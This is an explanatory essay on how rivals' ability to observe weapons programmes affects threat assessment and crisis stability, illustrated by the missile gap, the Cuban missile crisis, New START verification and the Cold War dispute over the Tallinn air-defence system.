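# How the Visibility of Weapons Development to Rivals Shapes Threat Assessment and Crisis Stability

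## What rivals can see of a weapons programme, and why it matters

Governments rarely know exactly what weapons their rivals are building. They use photographs, intercepted signals, published budgets, agents' reports and the rival's own announcements to form a threat assessment, a judgement of what the other state can do and intends to do. How accurate this judgement can be depends a great deal on the weapon. A missile silo is visible from above during the months it takes to dig, while a team writing software to break into a command network can work out of sight in an ordinary office. Observability is the extent to which a rival can learn of a programme's existence, size, performance and purpose without its owner's consent.

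An observer may see some of these four things and miss the rest. By 19 October 1962 American intelligence had found Soviet ballistic missiles in Cuba and knew where some of them were. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, therefore knew that the missiles existed and roughly how large the deployment was. They did not know that nuclear warheads were already on the island, or that eight missiles would be ready to launch by the next day, and they advised President Kennedy to invade at once. *Invisible Stop Signs* (LaMonica, 2021), a CSDS paper on secrecy and deterrence by a US Air Force major, points out the irony that the missiles were supposed to protect the island the Chiefs wanted to invade.

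### The channels of observation

Satellites are best at observing large, slow-moving or fixed objects outdoors, such as silos, shipyards and bomber bases. A state's national technical means are its satellites, radars and other sensors that it operates without its rival's cooperation. Some of these sensors are built to detect a single kind of event. Time's article *Defense*, on how the United States might police a nuclear test ban, listed aircraft that collect radioactive debris from the air, gauges that measure a blast's pressure wave, and radio receivers that detect the disturbance caused by an explosion at very high altitude.

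Such sensors can miss a programme entirely while it is still being designed. In the 1960s, the Americans could count Soviet launchers to within a hundred or so without knowing what warheads the missiles would later carry. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of that decade, forecast 600 to 700 operational Soviet launchers for fiscal year 1968, compared with 514 to 582 in an earlier intelligence estimate. He also reported no evidence of Soviet missiles carrying several warheads aimed at separate targets, and warned that such evidence might not appear until about three years before large-scale deployment.

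Test telemetry, the measurements that a missile in flight radios back to its engineers, fills part of that gap. A rival who records and decodes it can learn about the missile's range, payload and reliability.

| Channel | Existence | Size | Performance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other remote sensors | Good for large sites and nuclear tests, poor for laboratories | Good for silos, ships and aircraft, poor for warheads | Partial | Hints from siting and deployment |
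| Test telemetry | Good once flights begin | None | Good | Hints: high accuracy suits attacks on missile silos |
| Budgets | Partial, since secret lines stay out | Rough | Poor | Hints from the level of spending |
| Publications | Good for early research | Poor | Partial | Partial, through published doctrine |
| Spies | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, and hard to check |
| Voluntary disclosure | At the owner's choice | At the owner's choice | At the owner's choice | Claimed, and open to disbelief |

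Budgets reveal less than they appear to. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, criticises the Pentagon for publishing no comprehensive figure for the cost of modernising American nuclear weapons (*Costs for U.S. Nuclear Weapon Programs Continue to Spiral Out of Control*). Foreign analysts reading the same documents are no better informed. Some technologies are hard to measure by any of these routes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles.

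Unlike the other channels, disclosure is voluntary, and the rival has to decide whether to believe it. In the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) publicly gave the American totals as 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 41 Polaris submarines with a combined 656 launchers, and about 600 long-range bombers. The motive was deterrence. In remarks carried by The Press in *U.S. Nuclear Power* (1967), McNamara explained that having the force was not enough: "We must convince them we have it." The speech did not say where the submarines were, and most of them were hidden at sea at any moment. An owner can thus disclose a force's existence and size while hiding its location. This eases the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves restraint can also expose weaknesses to attack.

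### The security dilemma

Purpose is the hardest of the four to observe, and it matters most for what a rival does next. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that because no authority stands above states to enforce agreements, each has to look after its own safety, and many of the steps it takes make others less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever the British intended. This security dilemma can lead two states to arm against each other even when both would have been content with things as they were.

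Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If attack is easier and the two kinds of weapon look alike, peaceful states have to buy what aggressors buy, a situation Jervis calls "doubly dangerous". A state can protect itself without frightening others if defence is easier and the difference is clear. Fortifications come close to that ideal because they cannot be moved into a neighbour's territory, but most weapons fall well short of it. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga held that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at", and Jervis grants that anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely protective, covered Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973.

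Much of this argument depends on visibility. When offensive and defensive weapons differ, peaceful states can recognise one another. They also get a warning, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons before using them, and Jervis thinks this procurement "almost always" takes time and cannot be disguised. A state that trusts in the warning can keep its own forces small until it comes. If the state cannot see what a rival is building, it loses that reassurance, even if the rival is building only forts. Jervis adds that weapons which depend on surprise are nearly always offensive, so a concealed programme, once discovered, tends to look like proof of bad intent.

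A visible arms build-up may not prove aggressive intent. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain reasoned that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what it could want more arms for. His suspicion was correct. At the London naval conference of 1930 a Japanese spokesman drew much the same inference from America's insistence on a larger margin in heavy cruisers. Jervis argues that states underestimate how menacing they look, and so read other states' alarm as a sign of aggression. Seeing each other's weapons clearly does not correct this mistake.

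### Two kinds of stability

Arms race stability is the absence of strong incentives to build more or newer weapons in response to a rival. Crisis stability is the absence of strong incentives to strike first during a confrontation. Jervis ties arms race stability to whether a dollar spent on defence can offset a dollar spent on attack, and crisis stability to whether a state does better, with the forces it already has, by attacking or by absorbing an attack.

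Missiles on submarines can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, as long as nobody can find the submarines. This second-strike capability removes the reward for attacking first. The missiles are also poor weapons against other submarines, so one side can add to its fleet without forcing the other to respond. Peace here depends on rivals knowing that the fleet exists but not where the submarines are.

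The two kinds of stability can conflict. Schelling noted in the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict* that if the concern is surprise attack, more missiles may be safer than fewer, though most advocates of disarmament would expect the opposite. A state needs enough missiles left after a first strike to retaliate, and a low limit on missiles gives the attacker fewer targets to destroy.

Better knowledge can also make a crisis worse. In the 1950s both superpowers relied on bombers and missiles that were easy to destroy on the ground. Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. *Key Takeaways from Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a summary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that analysts' long-standing assumption that better surveillance calms crises may no longer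 hold now that conventional and nuclear forces increasingly share the same warning systems.

### Planning for the worst, or ignoring the unseen

When the evidence does not show how large a threat could be, defence planners can use worst-case planning, which means preparing for the most dangerous capability the evidence does not rule out instead of the most likely one. In his 1967 speech, McNamara recommended preparing for "a worst plausible case". An internal Pentagon paper, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, asked for forces that would be large enough even if war broke out under the worst conditions planners could reasonably postulate.

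Planners prepare for the worst case because overestimating an enemy's missiles wastes money, while underestimating them may leave a country unable to retaliate and therefore unable to deter an attack. They may also have to act early, since a response to a new weapon may take longer to build than the roughly three years of warning McNamara expected. McNamara believed that the Soviet Union was not seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but he could not be certain. He called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because American forces had to be adequate either way.

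Jervis objects that building extra forces does more than use up money, because the rival can see those forces and has planners of its own. If each side builds against its highest estimate of the other's forces, each gives the other a reason to raise that estimate. Korda (2022), in *Increased Nuclear Secrecy Makes Us All Less Safe*, applies the point to present arsenals and blames needless secrecy about stockpiles and deployments for worst-case assumptions. Korda quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official, who argues that publishing total warhead numbers does not help an enemy defeat a force that can survive attack. That seems right for submarines at sea, but the argument is weaker for any weapon that a rival could counter once it knew the details.

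Planners often leave weapons they cannot see out of their assessments. On 27 October 1962, US Navy ships used practice depth charges and then hand grenades to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface near Cuba. The Navy had identified it as a Foxtrot, a class that did not normally carry nuclear weapons, and assumed it had none, but it carried a 15-kiloton nuclear torpedo. The submarine's captain thought he was under attack and announced that he would prepare the torpedo, but a senior officer talked him out of it.

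The Americans had not considered the torpedo at all, and worst-case planning covers only the possibilities that planners have thought of. The word "plausible" in McNamara's phrase is therefore important. Planners tend to exaggerate a suspected weapon if it is of a familiar kind and has a known factory behind it. A weapon that has left no trace, or that sounds fanciful, has no advocate in the budget meeting and tends to be ignored. LaMonica concludes that a secret weapon cannot deter, and the B-59 case supports this well. LaMonica's other example is harder to interpret. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it had never acknowledged its nuclear weapons, but they may have suspected the weapons existed and doubted that Israel would use them.

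### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

States often cannot remove dangerous ignorance by sharing what they know, as Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But suppose two states dispute a prize worth $100 and war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from war and will accept nothing less, and no division of $100 satisfies both. These conflicting expectations come from private information, which is what one state knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Talking does not remove the problem, because a weak state gains by claiming to be strong, and its rival knows that.

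Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japanese spies had learned a lot about Russian weaknesses in the region, but Japan's recent military reforms were little known abroad. Historians mostly agree that Japan would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have hurt its chances by revealing how it planned to win.

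Fearon criticises security dilemma arguments because mutual fear and growing arsenals do not by themselves explain why two states fail to find a bargain. A large advantage to striking first can explain it. Let a state's chance of victory be *p_f* if it attacks first and *p_s* if it waits to be attacked, and let both sides' costs of war be fractions of the prize. If *p_f* − *p_s* exceeds the sum of the two costs, at least one state would gain from a surprise attack under any peaceful division, even if neither state has secrets. Fearon expects this to be rare, but smaller first-strike advantages still narrow the range of possible agreements.

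Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replies that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. States nearly always hide something from each other but seldom fight, so a hidden weapon can raise the risk of war without making any particular war predictable.

### An illustration: when striking first pays

An example with invented numbers, of which only the proportions matter, can show how a suspected weapon affects a crisis. A government believes its rival may be about to attack. It would lose 60 by striking first, 100 by being struck first, and nothing by waiting if peace holds. If it puts the chance of attack at *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 100 × *p*. Striking first therefore has the smaller expected loss when *p* is above 60/100, or 60%.

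Suppose the government now suspects that the rival has a hidden weapon, which would raise the loss from being struck first from 100 to 300. The threshold for striking falls to 60/300, or 20%. A government that put the chance of attack at 30% would previously have waited, because it expected to lose 30 by waiting and 60 by striking. With the same belief about the rival's intentions, it now expects to lose 90 by waiting and 60 by striking, so it strikes. Suspicion lowers the threshold even if the weapon doesn't exist. If the government sees only an even chance that it does, the average loss from being struck first is 200 and the threshold is 30%.

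The example holds the cost of striking first at 60, which leaves out retaliation by any forces that survive the strike. If the hidden weapon would survive and hit back, that cost might rise to 180, and the threshold would return to 180/300, or 60%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether a first strike could destroy the suspected weapon.

An average also does not show how uncertain the result is. An expected loss of 60 could be a sure loss of 60 or a one-in-ten chance of losing 600, and a cautious leader will not treat these alike. Jervis observes that most statesmen hesitate before the uncertainties of war even when the visible evidence points to a quick victory. Doubt about whether a first strike would work can therefore discourage a government from attacking even while doubt about the rival's arsenal pushes it to attack.

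The probability of attack is not fixed either. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether two rational adversaries could go to war because each fears that the other, itself afraid of attack, will strike first. A rival that knows the government's threshold has dropped to 20% has more reason to expect an attack, and so to attack first. The government must then raise its own estimate of *p*.

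## The missile gap: how satellite photographs corrected an overestimate

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon able to carry a nuclear warhead from Soviet territory to the United States. Within three months it launched the first two artificial satellites, Sputnik I and II. For the next four years many American officials, senators and journalists believed that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, far more ICBMs than the United States, and they called this expected lead the missile gap. The US Air Force had predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 200 ICBM launchers in mid-1961. The actual number was four, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), a CIA history.

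The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. But his engineers were having trouble with the missile, which the Americans called the SS-6, and had not launched one since the previous May. American sensors detected the pause in testing. CIA analysts thought the Soviets had run into difficulties, while the Air Force assumed they had stopped testing because the missile was ready to deploy.

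### Forecasting a force that nobody had seen

The official forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret papers that the CIA wrote with the intelligence branches of the State Department and the armed services. A service that disagreed could add a footnote. After Sputnik, the agencies moved their forecast for the first usable Soviet ICBMs from 1960–61 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing note *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). They judged in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviet Union could have ten missiles by then, 100 a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten.

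The next year's estimate, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, explained in a footnote that analysts had picked the figures of 100 and 500 arbitrarily to measure Soviet industrial capacity, and were not estimating how many missiles Moscow wanted. The distinction disappeared in public debate. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, told senators that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, and critics of the administration said the gap would be even wider.

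CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) was the first estimate to forecast the force that the Soviets would probably deploy. By then the agencies had given up the idea of a Soviet crash programme. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 further test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but the Soviets had made only 15 by August. Even so, most of the agencies forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. With no photograph of an operational launch site, they calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles to cripple American bomber bases, and reasoned that its leaders would settle for a smaller but still substantial force. Six months later, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* conceded that the results of such calculations varied too much to be a reliable guide.

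With so little direct evidence, each agency's figure depended heavily on what it thought Moscow wanted. The Air Force believed the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and forecast 640 launchers for mid-1963. The Army and Navy leaned towards the lowest figures. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and think the footnotes served the services' short-term interests. This is plausible, because the Air Force operated the bombers and missiles that a large Soviet force would justify, and the other services competed with it for money.

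But the Army had a good argument. Its intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, because analysts had looked for launch sites and troop training and found neither. He wrote that dismissing this evidence as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who reviewed the episode in 1968, explains in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) that the estimators in the majority did not take the lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean there was none.

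### What the U-2 could and could not cover

The significance of a failed search depends on how much of the relevant area it covered. Suppose the Soviets had ten launch complexes scattered at random across the areas suitable for them. If photographs covered a tenth of those areas, analysts would have about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing none. If photographs covered half, the chance would fall to about one in 1,000.

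Until August 1960 the photographs came from the U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 70,000 feet. Its pictures were detailed, but each flight covered only a strip of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower allowed few flights because he feared the political consequences of losing a plane. A flight in July 1959, the first over the Soviet Union in more than 16 months, showed the Soviets expanding their test range at Tyuratam. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only Tyuratam.

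The Air Force took this to mean that the search was missing the missiles. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch, doubted that explanation. He used what American contractors had told his office about building missile bases in the United States to estimate that a Soviet force of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. All that activity would be much harder to hide in unphotographed territory than a launch pad.

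The best evidence was also too secret to use in public. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, could not tell the Senate about the U-2 when he testified in January 1960, and senators questioned him harshly about why the forecasts had dropped. Dulles then pressed for more flights. On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers took off to photograph suspected missile complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, among other targets. A Soviet missile shot down the plane before it reached either, and Eisenhower ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

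### CORONA and the estimate of September 1961

CORONA was a secret satellite programme that the public knew as a scientific project named Discoverer. Its first 13 missions failed to return a usable picture, according to the CIA's *About CORONA*. The next one, on 18 August 1960, worked, and its film came back to earth in a capsule. The film covered more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all previous U-2 flights combined, according to ASPRS (1997), an American professional society for remote sensing. The early pictures could show objects about 40 feet across. They were far less detailed than the U-2's, but clear enough to show something as large as a missile base.

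The first film contained no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs. A second successful mission in December photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk, yet in June 1961 the agencies still could not say whether they had found so few sites because the Soviets had built few or because the cameras had missed them. Better photographs that June and July settled the matter. Interpreters noticed that launch sites in the field closely resembled the pads at the test range, so they knew what to look for, and they ruled out many of the suspected areas.

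Other sources also helped correct the estimate. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the great ICBM force was a bluff. Monitoring of the test range showed that the Soviets had begun flying a new, smaller missile, which explained the small number of SS-6s. The SS-6 was reliable but enormous, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for its successor. American analysts had judged the SS-6's performance fairly well, but they took its continued testing as a sign of wide deployment and so overestimated the size of the force.

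In the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, dated 21 September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers. But the photographs supported their existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.

The table below compares the forecasts of ICBM launchers with the numbers analysts established later. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

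| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA director | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
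| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

Even the Army and Navy estimates for mid-1961 had been more than ten times too high. The majority's new forecast for mid-1963 was right. The Air Force had access to the same photographs, but its forecast was still off by a factor of nearly three, so the better photographs only narrowed the disagreement.

### The missiles the United States had already ordered

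By September 1961 the forecasts had affected American spending. In March, John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap the year before, asked Congress for ten more Polaris missile submarines, raising the planned fleet from 19 to 29, and for enough factory capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. The administration did not reverse these decisions when the estimate fell, and the United States went on to build the full force that McNamara listed in 1967.

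The United States had defensible reasons to continue its missile buildup. In the same estimate that lowered the Soviet force to 10–25 launchers, the agencies still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred, and thought it could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. New American missiles would take years to build, so the Pentagon was planning against that future force. Polaris submarines and Minuteman silos were also much harder to destroy than bombers on a runway, which was an advantage whatever the size of the Soviet force. But survivability is a reason to change the kind of missile, and does not by itself explain why the country needed 1,000 of them. Politics probably explains part of the number, because the Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted even more. In his 1967 speech on deterrence, McNamara admitted that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if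 it had had better information about Soviet plans.

### Telling Moscow

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave a speech in Hot Springs, Virginia. The State Department and Kennedy had approved it, and Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts. Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and many more medium ones that could reach the Soviet Union. He said that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in attacking first. He also announced that Polaris deliveries were speeding up and that Minuteman production capacity had grown.

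Khrushchev was then threatening Western access to Berlin. Gilpatric said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the speech was aimed at both Khrushchev and America's allies. A correspondent at Columbia University later told the biologist Joshua Lederberg that detailed briefings to NATO governments had reinforced the message, and that Washington knew Soviet agents had penetrated some of those governments. Moscow could therefore check the claim through its own spies, which made it far more believable than a boast it could not check.

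The corrected estimate reduced American fear of a surprise attack but gave the Soviets more reason to fear one. For four years Khrushchev had relied on missiles he did not have, and now the Americans knew how few he did have and roughly where they were. A small force at known locations is a tempting target, and some Americans were considering such an attack. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a memorandum of 5 September 1961, the White House aide Carl Kaysen criticised the existing nuclear war plan as ill-suited to the Berlin crisis and sketched a smaller American first strike on Soviet bomber and missile bases. Kennedy never adopted the idea, but Soviet leaders could not be sure of that.

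### The missiles in Cuba

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles secretly in Cuba. The Soviet Union's new ICBMs would not be ready in quantity until late 1962 at the earliest, but it had hundreds of medium-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba, though not from Soviet soil. The plan called for 40 launchers on the island. The Soviet Union then had 38 ICBM launchers at home, so the plan would have roughly doubled the number of land-based launchers able to hit American cities. There is a case for linking the decision to Gilpatric's speech, because the speech ended the bluff that had made such a gamble less necessary.

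The timing fits the idea that Gilpatric's speech prompted Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba, but other explanations fit too. Khrushchev knew his own weakness before Gilpatric described it, and would have wanted a quick remedy anyway. Others had also disclosed it before the speech. McNamara told reporters early in 1961 that there was no gap, and the columnist Joseph Alsop published the main finding of the September estimate within days. Khrushchev also had reason to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric himself described the deployment as a tactical step that complicated matters over Berlin and NATO, rather than a major strategic move. Soviet weakness was probably the main motive. Its exposure made a remedy more urgent, but there is no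 evidence that Khrushchev would have kept the missiles at home if Gilpatric had said nothing.

American analysts had overestimated the Soviet missile force for years, but they did not expect Soviet missiles in Cuba. An intelligence estimate of 19 September 1962, which Alpha History reproduces, described the build-up there as mainly defensive and ballistic missiles as unlikely. John McCone, Dulles's successor at the CIA, disagreed. In a memorandum in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, he recalled predicting the missiles in at least a dozen reports since August. A U-2 photographed them on 14 October.

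The discovery gave Washington a strong incentive to strike quickly, because the missiles stood in the open where bombers could destroy them, and more became ready to fire each day. The secrecy of the deployment added to the pressure, because Kennedy had publicly warned against such a deployment in September, believing it had not happened, and now had to act on the warning or abandon it. The photographs did not show the warheads already on the island, so an attack looked safer than it was.

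Washington found the missiles in Cuba before all of them were operational, which gave Kennedy's advisers about a week to argue. Gilpatric remembered deciding with McNamara over lunch to work out "something less than the air strike plan", and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw, American aircraft could watch Soviet ships carry the missiles away. *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*, an Air Force argument published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits American nuclear superiority with keeping the crisis from growing. That superiority may well have made Khrushchev more willing to retreat, but it had also given him a reason to send the missiles.

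### Did American planners always assume the worst?

The missile gap is the usual example of planners exaggerating what they cannot see, but the strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought the example was misleading. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, published by US defence secretaries from 1962 onwards, with the forces the Soviets later had. In 42 cases, the true number was above the top of the forecast range.

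McNamara's forecast for 1968 was already an upward revision. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972). It had 91 in mid-1963, so the total grew by an average of about 155 a year, slightly more than the highest rate the agencies had considered feasible in 1961.

However, Wohlstetter's sample begins just after the largest overestimate, and a count of launchers leaves out forecasts of what Soviet weapons could do. Analysts in the same years exaggerated Soviet missile defences. A low forecast also does not prove that a government planned modestly, since McNamara planned for a worst plausible case and the Pentagon could therefore underestimate the Soviet force and still build more than it needed.

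The study does show that planners don't always guess high. Analysts could use satellite photographs to count silos that existed or were under construction, but the photographs could not show whether Moscow had decided to build hundreds more. After badly overestimating in 1960, analysts may have grown wary of large numbers. They may also have believed that Moscow would accept being behind, which was an assumption about intentions, like the Air Force's belief in 1960 that Moscow wanted superiority.

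### Counting by treaty

Arms control agreements later protected this kind of observation. In the 1972 ABM Treaty on missile defences and a companion agreement on offensive missiles, both governments promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, or deliberately hide weapons from them. The START I treaty of 1991 added regular data exchanges, shared telemetry and on-site inspections.

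New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Every six months each side gave the other a breakdown of its forces by type and base, and it also reported when it moved or converted weapons. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile at a base and count its warheads, which satellites cannot do, though covers hid the warheads' design.

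Much of the verification under New START had stopped before the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States withheld its own data in response. The last totals that both sides declared were for September 2022, when the United States had 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,549. The lapse ended the treaty's numerical limits and its ban on interfering with satellites or concealing weapons from them. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections.

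Analysts now estimate the American and Russian arsenals from satellite images, other intelligence and whatever the governments choose to publish. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the military stockpiles in 2025 held about 3,700 warheads in the United States and 4,300 in Russia, including those in storage. The United States plans to replace older weapons with a new ICBM, the Sentinel, and at least 12 Columbia-class submarines, while Russia is replacing Soviet-era missiles with the Yars and the Sarmat.

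Either side could also add warheads to its existing missiles, and the other would find this hard to detect. The United States deploys about 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each, but the missile was designed to carry up to three. Under New START, a Russian inspector could check how many warheads a missile carried. A Russian planner who can only count silos and prepares for the worst has to allow for as many as 1,200 warheads.

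## Cold War missile defences: the Tallinn Line and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Analysts could count Soviet ICBMs in satellite photographs because a missile silo is hard to mistake for anything else, but sites for defensive missiles were harder to interpret. A fenced compound of launchers and radars might be an air defence against bombers or an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which tries to destroy nuclear warheads in flight. Telling them apart depends on knowing how fast the interceptor accelerates and how well the radar tracks, which a photograph doesn't show. The distinction mattered a great deal to American planners because a good enough missile defence could stop the retaliation on which deterrence rested.

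### The sites near Tallinn

In July 1964 a CORONA satellite returned film of new launch sites under construction near Tallinn, the capital of Soviet Estonia, and near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. The Tallinn site had room for five batteries of six launchers each, according to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, a history of the episode drawn from declassified files. The site had no missiles or electronics yet. Analysts knew that the Soviets were working on missile defence, because a U-2 had photographed two huge radars at the Sary Shagan test centre in April 1960. They could not tell whether the new sites were related to that work, so they gave the sites a label that covered both possibilities.

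That November the Soviets paraded a large interceptor, which the Americans named Galosh. The announcer boasted that it could hit ballistic missiles at great distances. Galosh turned out to belong to a separate system around Moscow, which everyone agreed was a missile defence. CIA analysts measured the Tallinn launch positions and judged that Galosh was probably too big to fit them.

At first the agencies agreed that it was too early to judge, but they divided as evidence accumulated. According to a CIA history, more data gave analysts more opportunities to interpret it differently. The National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet defences record the argument, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, at first sided with the Army and Air Force.

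| Estimate | Main text on the Tallinn system | Dissents |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Too early to judge | None |
| 1965 | Little or no use against missiles | DIA, Army and Air Force: more likely a missile defence |
| 1966 | Probably air defence, but missile defence possible | DIA, Army and Air Force: more likely a missile defence that could also hit aircraft |
| 1967 | Air defence, able at most to protect itself from missiles | DIA: missile role unlikely but possible. Army: missile defence where large radars could help. Air Force: missile defence over wide areas |
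| 1968 | Air defence, with a missile role unlikely but not excluded | Army and Air Force: some missile role |
| 1971 | Air defence | None |

### Radars, wings and shadows

Much of the dispute was about radar. The radars at the Tallinn sites turned mechanically, like those of older air defences. A missile defence seemed to need phased-array radars, which stay still, steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The Soviets had built a few phased-array radars, but many Tallinn sites lay outside those radars' range.

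In the 1967 estimate, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, the DIA's director, Joseph Carroll, assessed what the Tallinn system could do under different assumptions. With nuclear warheads and suitable computers, a site working alone might protect targets within 20 nautical miles. If the large radars also supplied it with data, about 30 of the complexes could defend wider areas, but only against attacks from the north and northwest. Carroll had seen no sign of these additions and thought a missile-defence role unlikely. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Jack Thomas, made the worst-case judgement that the system could defend wide areas even without the large radars. He pointed out that nobody had established the function of many Soviet radars, and that the evidence neither proved nor disproved the existence of the command network such a defence would need.

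Satellites were also worse than spy planes at resolving this question. When a U-2 crossed the Soviet Union, Soviet crews switched on their radars to track it and the Americans could record the signals, but the crews did not respond this way to satellites. Manteuffel reports that even in the mid-1970s the United States had never recorded the signals of a Tallinn missile engaging a target.

Analysts got better evidence from the Sary Shagan test range, though they misread it at first. In February 1966 they found a missile there about ten metres long, with a cluster of boosters and apparently no wings, which suggested a very fast weapon built to fly above the atmosphere. In August 1967 the CIA reported that this was the winged missile shown in later photographs, seen from another angle and obscured by a shadow. Wings are useful only in air, so the missile's main targets had to be aircraft. The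 CIA added that nobody had found facilities for nuclear warheads at the sites, and most analysts thought an interceptor this inaccurate would need nuclear warheads.

Each service's view also matched its interests, as a CIA officer noted in an internal memo after the 1967 estimate. The Army would operate any American missile defence, and a Soviet one strengthened the case for building it. The Air Force wanted new missiles, but it also had a real duty to make sure its existing ones could reach their targets. The Navy, whose submarines could fire from directions the sites did not cover, thought the system had "negligible capabilities" against missiles. These interests do not show which service was right.

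By 1968 the Army and Air Force were relying mostly on the argument that Moscow had little reason to spend so much on shooting down aircraft when missiles had become the greater threat. Manteuffel suggests that the Soviets had designed the system to stop the B-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber, and kept building it after the United States cancelled the plane. Earlier Soviet spending supports this explanation. McNamara told President Johnson in 1966 that the Soviets had spent substantially more than the United States on defence against bombers for over a decade, and had wasted most of the money, since about 85% of American bombers could still get through. The system's missile, which NATO called the SA-5, later went to several countries and proved unable to intercept ballistic missiles.

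CIA analyst Stevens, in *'Foretesting' Soviet ABM Systems*, criticised similar reasoning about the large radars. A colleague had invented a missile defence that would fit one radar's appearance and signals, shown mathematically that it would work, and so assumed that the Soviets were building it. Stevens replied that technical intelligence "must be content with delimiting the possibilities". According to The Space Review, President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, said Johnson was fed up with "fables" about Soviet missile defences.

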